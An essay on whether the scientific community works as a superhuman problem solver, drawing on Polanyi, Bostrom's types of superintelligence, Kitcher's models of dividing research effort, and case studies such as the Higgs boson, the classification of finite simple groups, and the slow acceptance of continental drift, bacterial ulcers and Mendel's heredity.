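# Science as a collective problem solver and the limits on its speed

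## What is being judged when science is called a superhuman problem solver

The scientific community consists of all working researchers together with their journals, instruments, training and stored knowledge. Nobody is in charge of it, and its members work for different employers in different countries. Most of them will never meet. The community has nevertheless solved problems far beyond any one of them. Thousands of people worked on sequencing the human genome, and thousands more on the particle collider in which physicists found the Higgs boson. Some writers therefore describe science, or humanity as a whole, as a superhuman intelligence that already exists. The description is partly right, but how far it holds depends on the problems considered and on what the community is compared with.

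### How scattered researchers form one system

Scientists connect their work mainly by publishing it, which lets others see their results and build on them. In *The Republic of Science*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) argued that scientists coordinate without anyone directing them, because each adjusts their work to the results others have achieved. He compared this to a group trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. Dividing the pieces equally and leaving each helper to work alone would fail, since few of the pieces in any one share would fit each other. Putting one person in command would also fail, because the group would be only as effective as that person. Polanyi concluded that the helpers do best when they work in sight of each other, so that everyone can see each new piece go in and look for the next step it makes possible.

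Researchers sort published work by criticizing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* treats John Stuart Mill, Charles Sanders Peirce and Karl Popper as the main forerunners of the view that criticism is a social activity. Popper held that science advances by showing theories to be false. Few philosophers now accept that as a description of scientific method, but the point about criticism doesn't depend on it. A rival is better placed to find a theory's flaws than someone who has spent five years working on it.

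Researchers also spread themselves over different problems, and over rival approaches to the same problem. Philosophers call this the division of cognitive labour. As a result, nobody can personally check more than a small part of what they rely on, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists trust among co-authors and the reliability of peer review (in which other specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it) among the field's central concerns. Training gives researchers better grounds for this trust. It teaches newcomers, in about ten years, to use methods that took centuries to develop, and it gives the members of a field roughly the same idea of what counts as evidence.

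The community also includes scientists who have died. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even a small, isolated band of people may belong to a larger collective intelligence if one counts its ancestors, because each generation passes its results to the next. Science also passes on its results, and with better records than any such band had.

It is debatable whether science counts as an intelligence. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* argues that organisations do, because economists routinely model them as having preferences and they have great power to steer events towards those preferences. The essay reports that Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on AI risk, disagreed because he thought organisations less versatile than people. Science fits the essay's criteria less well than a company does, since it has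 no single set of preferences, and Muehlhauser's objection applies to it in full, since the scientific community cannot hold a conversation. But Bostrom calls firms, academic communities and countries loosely defined "systems" that can solve certain classes of intellectual problem, and one can measure how well they do so without settling whether they think.

### Three ways to exceed a human mind

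Bostrom uses "superintelligence" for intellects that greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general domains, and he distinguishes three forms of it.

A *speed superintelligence* can do "all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. Nick Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain detailed enough to do the brain's intellectual work. At ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. The outside world would not speed up with it, so such a mind would prefer working with digital objects to waiting for physical ones.

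A *collective superintelligence* is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Here Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein turns up once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, along with far larger numbers of slightly lesser talents. (On the same assumption the real Earth of 2014, with about seven billion people, had on average less than one.)

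A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". There is no known example, so Bostrom explains the idea through animals. Chimpanzees and dolphins do not come near human abilities even with intensive training, and neither do ants, although they live in large, well-ordered societies. He attributes the difference largely to brain architecture, and more time or more individuals do little to make up for it. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above us in intelligence as we are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. The broader term "stronger reasoner" covers any system, real or hypothetical, whose individual thinking is better in kind than the best human's, by any margin.

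The scientific community is clearly a collective, but it is not a collective superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, because it is one of the current cognitive systems that a superintelligence must vastly outperform. Bostrom deliberately sets the baseline at the early twenty-first century, since humanity's collective ability has already grown enormously. World population alone has risen at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended with the last ice age, and spoken language, and perhaps writing and printing, may each have brought a jump of comparable size. Present humanity might already look close to superintelligent against a Pleistocene baseline, so Bostrom's choice of baseline makes the term refer to a change that has not happened yet. He rules out a 50% rise in world population as too small, and he doubts that the internet has so far been a large enough boost.

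Bostrom's earlier definition compares a superintelligence with a person. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains. The scientific community easily outperforms any one person on a great many problems, so the only obstacle to calling it a superintelligence in this sense is whether a community counts as "an intellect" at all. If the comparison is with present-day humanity instead, nothing that existed in 2014 qualifies. One can therefore consistently hold that science is already superhuman and that it is not a superintelligence, and much of the disagreement on this subject is about which comparison to use.

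### Problems that split and problems that may not

Adding people helps with some problems much more than with others. According to Bostrom, a collective does best where people can break a problem into parts, work on the parts in parallel and verify each solution independently. He mentions the space shuttle, whose components different engineers could design. In science, the laboratories that sequenced the human genome divided the chromosomes among themselves, and each could check its own stretch.

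Work in which each step depends on the one before gains little from a crowd. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to Bostrom's chapter for an online reading group, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one, when the luckiest or most skilful of them hit on it. The guide also suggests that a fast mind could do anything a comparable crowd could, with one possible exception. A crowd often has a variety of knowledge and approaches that a single person lacks, and for science this is a large exception.

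Polanyi's jigsaw lies somewhere in between. Nobody can divide it up in advance, because the place of one piece depends on the pieces around it, but anyone can see whether two pieces fit. So a collective can make progress on a problem that doesn't divide neatly, as long as people can check each small advance on its own. Much of science is like this. For example, a chemist can run a colleague's reaction without knowing how the colleague thought of it.

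Bostrom's stronger claim is that an ordinary collective may be unable to solve some problems at all. These problems would have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could verify separately, and they might require concepts too deep or too complicated for present humans to discover or use. He suggests some kinds of art and strategy, and "perhaps" some scientific breakthroughs, as examples. He asks whether an office building full of hack writers could have produced an equivalent of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. *Are corporations superintelligent?*, from AISafety.info, makes a similar argument that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, as Einstein did.

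These are guesses about experiments that nobody can run. Einstein is a less clear case than Proust, since he worked with a geometry that Riemann and other mathematicians had already developed. Bostrom concedes that he cannot say exactly which problems he means, and suggests, half seriously, that we may not be intelligent enough to conceive of them. He also allows that a collective could first make itself more intelligent and then return to the problem. The claim seems plausible to me only in a weaker form, that some problems are so hard to divide that extra people add very little.

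In principle, a person with unlimited paper and time could carry out any computation that a machine can by following the rules of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Bostrom grants this in a note, but replies that a typical person with an IQ of 85 could learn to follow those rules and would still, for all practical purposes, never arrive at general relativity. Calling a problem "out of reach" thus means that it can't be solved in a reasonable time, so judging what a system can solve requires considering how fast it works.

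### Four stages and three questions

Scientific work has four stages. Somebody produces an idea. Other people check it, by going through the argument or by replication, which means repeating a study with new data to see whether the finding appears again. Most of the relevant researchers come to accept it as correct. Then researchers build on it.

Extra people help more with some stages of science than others. Many people can try rival approaches at once, and only one of them has to find the right idea. Checking can be divided easily when a result has separable parts, but not when a reader has to grasp the whole argument before judging any of it. Acceptance can hardly be divided at all, because each member of a field has to make up their own mind, and a larger field has more minds to change and more papers competing for attention. One commenter under *Superintelligence 5* considers this the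 main limit on the speed of science, arguing that research activity can scale but the recognition and spread of its results cannot. Others in the same discussion instead blame the exhaustion of easy discoveries. The evidence the commenter describes, counts of major advances per scientist, does not distinguish between the two explanations.

Some results also have to come before others, however many researchers there are. Another commenter there, who worked on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), recalls that the first experiment by Novoselov and Geim was fairly simple once they had the idea, and that many laboratories could have done it. Some years later, a publishable paper in the same area could require an experiment nobody could have started with, in which researchers placed boron nitride between two layers of graphene, positioned wires exactly, and then destroyed the base on which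 it all sat.

The judgement on science as a problem solver then comes down to three questions:

- How far does the community reach beyond its best member?
- How fast does it move? The slowest part is often the acceptance lag, the time between the first adequate statement of a correct idea and its acceptance by most of the relevant field.
- How often is it wrong, whether by accepting false findings or by turning away true ones?

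Questions about science's lags and failed replications are narrower than the question of how intelligent the scientific community is, and easier to answer. The critique *machine learning futures 6* (2016) criticizes Bostrom's book for not defining intelligence, and contrasts this with machine tools. Engineers define precision by the tolerance to which they can make a part, so they can state exactly where machines became more precise than the human hand. Lags in years and failed replications per hundred are cruder measures than tolerances, but researchers can count them.

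Speed affects error, since a field that accepted every new claim on the day of publication would have no acceptance lag but many false beliefs. Some slowness also comes from being a collective. *Superintelligence 5* observes that companies, governments and academic fields move slowly compared with their own members. Its example is a shop assistant at Target, the American retail chain, who can try to stop a thief at once, while the company may have taken months or years to work out the procedures that put the assistant there. Similarly, a physicist can change her mind in an afternoon, but the field of physics takes longer to revise its accepted views.

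The answers matter because a stronger reasoner would have to compete with the whole community rather than with its most gifted member. Bostrom distinguishes a "human baseline", the ability of a representative adult with access to modern information and tools, from a "civilization baseline", humanity's combined intellectual capability, both as of about 2014. If science is only a little more capable than its best members, a machine that could outthink the best scientist would soon outperform the whole community. If science is far more capable, such a machine might beat every individual and still lag behind the community for a long time. The AI researcher François Chollet and the AI-risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have drawn opposite lessons from how much humanity achieves collectively.

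The causes of delay in science matter as much as its length. If correct ideas wait decades because people are slow to give up old ones, a stronger reasoner that recognised good arguments at once could make progress sooner. If they wait because a clinical trial has to run its course, the reasoner would have to wait too. A single reasoner might also make fewer errors, but it would have no rivals to catch the ones it made. Better thinking doesn't translate directly into advantage either. In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (discussed in section 8), the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects to the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in power. Mathematics is the natural place to start comparing such a reasoner with the scientific community, because a proof needs no laboratory, and the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 have made this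 possible.

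## Comparing what the community achieves with what its best member could

A community of researchers can outdo its best member in three ways. It can produce more than one person could in a lifetime (output). It can establish results too large for any one person to hold in mind (grasp). And it can draw better conclusions than its best member would from the same evidence (judgement). Science clearly exceeds any individual in output and, with some qualification, in grasp. Its advantage in judgement is much harder to show.

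The comparison depends on what the best member is allowed to keep. It is fairer if the best scientist keeps today's libraries and instruments, and we consider only what she could add alone. Polanyi's version favors the community too much, because he imagined isolating scientists from each other completely. Each would work for a while on problems drawn from what everyone already knew, then run out of them, and science would come to a standstill.

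### The Higgs boson

In 1964 Peter Higgs and a handful of other theorists proposed a way for elementary particles to acquire mass, which implied that a new particle existed. Finding it took 48 years and the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which protons collide. Two teams of about 3,000 people each, ATLAS and CMS, announced the discovery in July 2012. They later pooled their data and measured the particle's mass as about 125.1 GeV, some 133 times that of a proton, with an uncertainty of about 0.2%.

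*Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) has more than 5,000 authors. The physics takes up nine of its 33 pages, and the rest is an alphabetical list of names, with numbers marking each person's institution but no indication of who did what. If every author had contributed only one year, the total would still be 125 forty-year careers.

Different groups of physicists built the parts of each detector that track charged particles, measure energy and detect muons (heavier relatives of the electron). Others wrote software or analysed one kind of decay, since the Higgs boson breaks up almost at once and physicists see only what it leaves behind. The two teams also served as a check on each other, because their detectors differed in design and each team analysed its own collisions. But the original idea came from theorists who worked alone or in twos and threes, and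 their 1964 papers are a few pages long.

Many physicists understand what the Higgs boson is and why an excess of collisions at one particular mass is evidence for it, but none of them could personally vouch for every detector part, calibration and line of code behind that excess. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) mention projects of this sort, in which no individual understands the whole or what each member contributed.

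### The classification of finite simple groups

In mathematics, a group is a set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups in essentially one way, so *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* (2018) compares simple groups to prime numbers. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

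The work began with Évariste Galois, who, according to *A short introduction to Monstrous Moonshine* (2019), introduced the basic ideas in 1832 and proved that certain groups are simple. Otto Hölder later asked for a full list. In 1911 William Burnside conjectured that, apart from the easy cases, every simple group has an even number of elements. Walter Feit and John Thompson announced a proof of about 250 pages in 1963, and in 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for completing the list. The mathematician Thomas Hales writes in *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) that the effort consumed a whole generation of group theorists.

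In 1994 Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon put the existing proof at 10,000 to 15,000 journal pages in some 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians, as quoted in *Local recognition of reflection graphs on Coxeter groups* (2008). *Quantitative characterization of finite simple groups* (Shi, 2023) gives more than 15,000 pages. *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* gives 1,300 for the full proof, which is hard to reconcile with the other counts and is closer to the length of the last missing piece alone. At ten pages a day, 250 days a year, reading 10,000 to 15,000 pages would take four to six years. So one person could read the proof within a career, but could hardly have written it.

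Mathematicians split the problem by cases. They supposed that some simple group was missing from the list, took the smallest such group, and showed case by case that it couldn't exist. Different people could take different cases, though each relied on what others had proved. Within a case the work divided much less well. Anyone who wanted to check Feit and Thompson's theorem had to follow a single argument for 250 pages. (In the Polymath projects, mathematicians later tried to share out single proofs more finely, online.)

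Gorenstein probably came closest to understanding the whole proof of the classification, but he was wrong when he declared it complete in 1981. The proof for one case, the quasithin groups, rested on a long unpublished manuscript that turned out to be unfinished, and Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap only in 2004.

Mathematicians have since tried to make the proof manageable for a single reader. A more detailed and direct second version had reached 5,000 pages by 2018. Georges Gonthier's team wrote a formal proof of one part, the Feit–Thompson theorem, which takes up about 2% of the original pages. A small program can check the formal proof line by line, without anyone having to keep all of it in mind.

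### Does the community judge better?

Polanyi asked how scientists can have a joint opinion when each understands only a tiny fraction of science. He answered that each can judge work a little beyond their own specialty. These areas overlap, so chains of people who can check their neighbours' work run from astronomy to medicine. Scientific opinion is therefore spread across thousands of people, each of whom holds only a fragment of it and accepts the rest at second hand.

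This explains how scientists come to agree, but they could agree on something false. In Polanyi's own example, their shared judgment turned out well. In June 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments that seemed to show hydrogen atoms transferring surprisingly large energies to a metal wire when they struck it. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but none of them believed the result or thought it worth repeating. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing. He admitted, though, that scientific opinion is sometimes mistaken and can suppress original work for a time. He accepted this as necessary to keep out cranks.

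On continental drift, the scientific community did worse than one of its members. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move continents, and most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory. A few kept working on it, notably Alexander du Toit, who had the same evidence as everyone else and was right. But we pick out du Toit because we now know the answer. Rayleigh was also an eminent dissenter, and he was wrong. A fair test would have to name the best judge before anyone knew who was right, and neither example meets that condition.

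A more promising argument for the community doesn't require it to judge better than its members. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists in 1787 choosing between the phlogiston theory, on which burning releases a substance, and Lavoisier's new chemistry. At noon on 23 April the evidence shifts from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against. Every chemist is rational, so they all soon change sides. Kitcher calls this a badly run community, because when the evidence is that close, someone should keep working on the other theory in case it is true.

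### How rewards spread researchers out

Polanyi thought that scientists who adjust to each other's published results organise research as efficiently as possible. He compared those results to prices in a market, because each scientist can use them to find the next useful step. This leaves open how many people should take the same step. Kitcher used a model to answer that question for a simple case.

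Suppose 100 chemists want the structure of a molecule, and there are two ways to find it. Approach A will succeed with a probability of at most 0.5, approach B with at most 0.3, and they can't both succeed. With *n* people working on it, an approach has a chance of success equal to

*p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is its maximum chance and *k* measures how quickly it responds to extra people. With *k* = 0.1, the first ten people bring an approach to 63% of its maximum, and each later arrival adds less.

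A chemist who wants to use the better method will choose A. If all of them do, the community has a 50% chance of success. Kitcher finds the best split by maximising the sum of the two chances, which assigns (*kN* + ln *p*A − ln *p*B) / 2*k* chemists to A, where *N* is the total number of chemists. Here that is (10 + 0.51) / 0.2, or about 53.

Now suppose the chemists care only about winning a prize. If an approach succeeds, everyone working on it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance is the approach's chance of success divided by the number of people on it. People switch approaches until nobody gains by moving. When the approaches respond quickly to effort, this leaves about *N* × *p*A / (*p*A + *p*B) chemists on approach A, which is 62.5 here. Checking whole numbers gives 63.

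| How the 100 choose | On A | On B | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes the better approach | 100 | 0 | 50.0% |
| Everyone pursues the prize | 63 | 37 | 79.2% |
| Best split for the community | 53 | 47 | 79.5% |

One chemist working alone on A would have a 4.8% chance of success. The prize-seekers put slightly too many people on A, but this barely lowers the community's chance of success, and they do far better than chemists who all want to use the best method. The whole gain comes from hedging between methods, since nobody in this example knows more than anyone else.

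The result is less favorable when progress is slow. With *k* = 0.01, the best split is 76 people on A and 24 on B, which gives a 33.0% chance of success. The prize-seekers all stay on A, which gives a 31.6% chance, because the first person to move to B would lower their own chance of winning the prize from 0.316% to 0.299%.

Approaches that need a critical mass are a bigger problem. In Kitcher's second type of success function, an approach's chance of success rises slowly as the first people join, then quickly, and then levels off. Suppose each approach needs 30 people to reach its maximum and all 100 researchers start on A. One person who left for B would have a 0.1% chance of the prize, against 0.5% for staying, so everyone stays and the community's chance of success is 50%. But if seven people move together, each has a 0.59% chance, and others then gain by following until the split is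 63 to 37 and the community's chance is 80%. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can bring a whole group of graduate students along. He also finds that a community can become so large that self-interest leaves everyone on the same approach, which might be one small cause of falling research productivity.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens used a similar model to explain the priority rule, under which the first person to make a discovery gets the credit and anyone close behind gets little or nothing. He compared it with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards researchers according to how much they raise their own project's chance of success. Marge rewards a second success even if the first has already given society nearly all the benefit. Because the priority rule doesn't do this, it draws more researchers to the more promising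 project, and Strevens argues that this comes closer to the best split between projects. The argument applies to problems with one answer, such as the structure of DNA, where finding the answer again is of little use.

Both models leave the case for the community incomplete. Kitcher's prize-seekers usually come close to the best split and sometimes reach it, as they do in the critical-mass example once enough of them have moved. It is impressive that many self-interested people can do as well as one perfectly informed planner, but they can't do better, because Kitcher defines the best split as the one an all-knowing "philosopher-monarch" would order. Polanyi's argument against putting one person in command was about human directors, and it may not hold for a stronger reasoner.

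Hedging also has a limit. Kitcher extends his model to rival theories, where the community has to weigh the value of settling the question later against the value of backing the right theory now. If each theory has enough people to give it a full chance, splitting the community is better when

*p* × *u*2 > (*q*1 − *q*2) × *u*1

Here *q*1 and *q*2 are the probabilities that each theory is true, *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems, *u*1 is the value of everyone having worked on the true theory from the start, and *u*2 is the smaller value of settling the matter after a split. If *p* is 0.5 and *u*2 is half of *u*1, splitting is better as long as the leading theory is less than 62.5% likely to be true. The chemists should clearly divide at 51–49 but not at 90–10. A few holdouts like du Toit guard against the leading theory being wrong while diverting much less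 effort than an even split, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off with them even if the evidence was against drift.

### Objections to the models

Kitcher's chemists need to know how many people are working on each approach and how likely each is to succeed. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, tested what happens when scientists lack some of this knowledge. They simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with equal rewards, one of which needed more people. When every scientist could see what all the others were doing, most of them correctly chose the harder project. When each could see only half the full distance, most chose the easier project, and at less than about 30% of it, nobody worked on the harder one. A scientist who can't see how many others are on the easy project overestimates how much she would contribute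 to it.

Disagreement about how hard the projects are did much less damage. When Muldoon and Weisberg let these beliefs vary, between 1% and 12% of the 500 scientists ended up on the wrong project. Ignorance of what colleagues are doing is therefore the more serious problem, although the simulation probably exaggerates it. The simulated scientists ignore everyone they can't see, while real scientists usually know when a subject is crowded. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that scientists mostly see people who work on similar things, and have no good way of estimating how large their field is.

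They also question what the probabilities mean. Chemists who worked on phlogiston had no chance of finding the true principles of chemistry, however many of them there were, so a figure like 0.3 can only be a bet, and different scientists will bet differently. Kitcher had conceded that exact probabilities are an idealisation, but defended them as a sharper version of scientists' rough sense that too many people are pursuing one method.

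In Weisberg and Muldoon's 2009 model, scientists explore instead of choosing between fixed projects. They move around a grid of 10,201 squares, each standing for one way of approaching a topic, and most of the valuable squares lie on two hills. "Controls" ignore everyone else and climb when they can. Ten controls found both peaks in 95 of 100 runs, taking between 553 and 43,004 rounds. "Followers" prefer neighboring squares that others have already visited. Ten followers never found both peaks, and 200 found both in only 12% of runs. Four hundred followers explored 17% of the valuable squares before they stopped making progress, while 400 controls explored 24% in 500 rounds and 69% in 10,000.

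So learning from other people's results, which Polanyi considered the source of science's strength, made these communities worse. "Mavericks", who avoid squares that others have visited, did far better than either group, and a few of them also made followers more productive. But followers did badly largely because Weisberg and Muldoon's rules let them see only the eight squares around them, and they often ended up circling on their own trails. In a version by other modellers, scientists can learn about more distant work and move to it. Dividing the labour then helps, and it helps more the better informed and more flexible the scientists are. It stops helping if they know too little about other work or are too reluctant to change subject. Both versions suggest that a community gains from its size only if its members use each other's results to do something different.

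Other critics accept that rewards influence what scientists choose to work on but doubt that the priority rule guides those choices well. In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider (2021) point out that credit comes from individual scientists, not a committee, and that they credit whoever they hear about first. In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's famous proof about quantum mechanics, but hardly anyone noticed. John Bell found it independently in 1964 and got the credit. In Rubin and Schneider's simulations of 100 scientists, when two scientists made the same discovery at the same time, well-connected people usually got the credit. If some people can expect less credit for the same work, the rewards no longer steer everyone as Strevens assumed. Romero (2017) adds that Strevens assumes findings will replicate, while the priority rule gives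 scientists little reason to check.

Modellers have rarely compared these results with data. According to *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*, simulations of science can serve as evidence about real science only if their results survive changes in the assumptions. The paper tries this out on a historical case, using a model based on work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman. One case can show that a model fits, but not how often real fields come close to the best split of researchers between rival approaches. Measuring that would require counting how many researchers are working on each approach while the question is still open.

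## Measuring how long correct ideas wait for acceptance

To measure an acceptance lag, a historian has to decide who first stated the correct idea adequately and when most of the field accepted it. It also helps to know when the decisive evidence first existed, because otherwise a field that waited fifty years for an instrument looks the same as one that ignored good evidence for fifty years.

The date an idea was accepted is uncertain because scientists don't vote on theories. Historians use the date of a textbook, consensus panel or survey, or the year opponents stopped publishing, and these can be a decade apart. The date the idea was first proposed is usually even harder to determine. People who turned out to be right had often stated only part of the idea or combined it with something false, and anyone who already knows the answer can find vague hints of it in earlier work. Continental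 drift, the bacterial cause of stomach ulcers and Mendel's laws of heredity are probably the best-known slow cases, and the lag in each changes by decades depending on which dates are chosen.

### Continental drift

In January 1912, Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, first presented his theory that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since moved apart. He published a book on it in 1915. He noted that the coastlines on either side of the Atlantic fit together, that similar rock formations lie on both sides, and that fossils of the same land animals turn up on continents that an ocean now separates. He also pointed to traces of ancient glaciers in places that are now hot.

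Wegener's opponents replied that sunken land bridges could account for the fossils and that the fit of the coastlines might be a coincidence. He suggested that the Earth's rotation and the pull of the Sun and Moon moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. Wegener also thought that the continents pushed through the ocean floor, and that Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres or even tens of metres a year, when the real figure is about two centimetres.

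Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes proposed that slow currents in the hot rock beneath the crust carry the continents. This is close to the modern view, but nobody could test it then. In the 1950s, geophysicists measured the magnetism of old rocks and found that the records from Europe and North America agreed only if the two continents had moved. In 1962 the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new sea floor forms at ridges in the middle of the oceans and spreads outwards. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews saw in 1963 how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, so a spreading sea floor should carry stripes of rock magnetised in alternate directions, in the same pattern on both sides of a ridge. The Canadian geophysicist Lawrence Morley had the same idea that year, but two journals rejected his paper. Ship surveys published in 1966 showed the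 matching pattern clearly, and by about 1968 most of the field accepted that continents move, as parts of rigid plates that include the sea floor.

The lag in accepting continental drift is 56 years if counted from Wegener, nearly 40 from Holmes, six from Hess and two from the ship surveys. Counting from Wegener means crediting him with a correct theory, although he was wrong about the forces and speeds. Counting from the ship surveys leaves out everything geologists could have inferred from fossils and glaciers. A well-informed geologist in 1930 had good reason to think that continents had moved but also to doubt every explanation of how.

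### The bacterial cause of ulcers

The usual dates for ulcers, 1982 and 1994, give a much shorter lag of twelve years. In 1982 Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, and Barry Marshall, a young doctor there, isolated a spiral bacterium, later named *Helicobacter pylori*, from patients' stomachs. In 1994 an independent panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) concluded in its consensus statement, *Helicobacter pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease*, that every ulcer patient who carries the bacterium should take antibiotics.

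But Warren and Marshall weren't the first to see bacteria in the stomach or to connect them with ulcers. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, date the first sighting under a microscope to 1875 and describe a small 1940 study by Freedberg and Barron that found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients. Science-Based Medicine's *The case of John Lykoudis revisited* is about a Greek doctor who began treating ulcers with antibiotics in the late 1950s and may have found their cause long before Warren and Marshall. *Helicobacter pylori the Latent Human Pathogen or an Ancestral Commensal Organism* credits Steer with first suggesting the link between the bacteria and ulcers in 1975, and Warren and Marshall with confirming it in 1984.

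| Start of the lag | Event | Years until the 1994 statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1875 | Bacteria seen in stomach ulcers | 119 |
| 1940 | Spiral bacteria found in ulcer patients | 54 |
| Late 1950s | Lykoudis treats ulcers with antibiotics | About 36 |
| 1975 | Steer suggests a link | 19 |
| 1982 | Warren and Marshall isolate the bacterium | 12 |
| 1984 | Warren and Marshall confirm the link | 10 |

The early dates look less impressive in context. People who saw bacteria in 1875 didn't know which of them, if any, could cause an ulcer. In the early twentieth century a researcher named Turck blamed one bacterium, but others could not reproduce his findings. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought spread from infected teeth and tonsils, and he recommended surgically removing the infected parts. His results did not replicate either, and by 1940 critics had rightly rejected his theory.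 Doctors who dismissed the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1940 were mostly dismissing a bad version of it.

According to the usual story, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer ended interest in the bacterial theory of ulcers in 1954. He examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings, because he used a stain that doesn't reveal spiral bacteria. Freedberg and Barron had already warned about the method in a paper that Palmer cited. The philosopher Kevin Zollman and others have used the episode as an example of a field that went wrong even though each member acted reasonably, because one mistaken result reached everybody at once. Radomski and his co-authors tested the usual story by searching the English-language literature on ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. They concluded that researchers had largely abandoned the bacterial theory before he published,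 so his study could at most have confirmed their decision.

Doctors meanwhile attributed ulcers to stomach acid, and treatments based on that theory worked. "No acid, no ulcer" had been a slogan since 1910. From the 1940s surgeons cut the nerve that controls acid secretion, and according to Radomski and colleagues this remained the most effective treatment until the late 1970s. The acid-blocking drugs that followed healed ulcers, but the ulcers tended to come back, and the acid theory did not adequately explain why.

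After 1982 there were still good reasons for doubt. Most people who carry the bacterium never develop an ulcer, and researchers could not produce ulcers in animals by infecting them. As late as 1994 the NIH panel considered the link to ulcers harder to prove than the link to gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. The panel relied mainly on evidence that when doctors eliminated the bacterium, the proportion of patients whose ulcers returned within a year fell to less than 10%. It recommended treatment even though it was still unclear how a bacterium living mainly in the stomach could cause an ulcer further down, in the duodenum.

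Marshall and his colleagues had published a controlled trial of this kind in 1988, and larger ones appeared up to 1993. The lag after decisive evidence was between one and six years, depending on how many trials one thinks a cautious doctor should have required. BioWorld, a trade publication, remarked in 1994 that the panel's data had long been available. In 1993, some advice to clinicians still reserved antibiotics for patients whose ulcers did not respond to the usual drugs or came back during treatment.

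### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel, a monk in Brünn (now Brno), crossed pea plants for eight years and counted the offspring. When he crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled ones, all the offspring had round seeds, but in the next generation about a quarter of the seeds were wrinkled. He explained the three-to-one ratio by supposing that each plant carries two factors for a trait and passes one at random to each offspring. He published this in 1866 in the proceedings of the local natural history society.

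Few people read Mendel's 1866 paper on peas, and hardly anyone cited it. He sent copies to other botanists and corresponded for years with a leading one, Carl Nägeli, who encouraged him to work on hawkweed. This was bad luck, since hawkweed often sets seed without fertilisation and doesn't show the ratios Mendel had found in peas. Mendel died in 1884. In 1900 Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently published the same ratios from their own crosses and acknowledged Mendel's paper.

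Mendel's idea is usually said to have waited 34 years, from his 1866 paper until botanists noticed it in 1900, but many biologists still rejected it then as a general account of heredity. The statistician Karl Pearson and his allies studied traits that vary smoothly, such as height, and thought Mendel's ratios covered only special cases. Biologists moved towards agreement after 1910, when Thomas Hunt Morgan's group began locating Mendel's factors on the chromosomes of fruit flies. In 1918 Ronald Fisher showed mathematically that many such factors acting together produce smooth variation. If acceptance came in about 1915, the lag was 49 years, including 15 after biologists had learned of Mendel's work. The starting date is also disputed, because Mendel wrote about hybrids and some historians doubt that he meant to offer a general theory of heredity.

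### What the years consisted of

During the lag before acceptance, a correct idea may be waiting for evidence, for a mechanism that makes the evidence believable, or for people to notice it. It may also meet resistance, meaning that people know the idea and the evidence but still reject it. The following estimates are rough and use the usual dates for each case.

| | Continental drift, 1912–1968 | Ulcers, 1982–1994 | Heredity, 1866–1900 |
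|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Most of the 56 years | 6 to 11 years | Little |
| Mechanism | Until 1962, over the same years | None; the panel went ahead without one | Little before 1900 |
| Not noticed | About ten years outside Germany | Very little | Nearly all 34 years |
| Resistance | Some, hard to separate from fair doubt | 1 to 6 years | Little before 1900, up to 15 years after |

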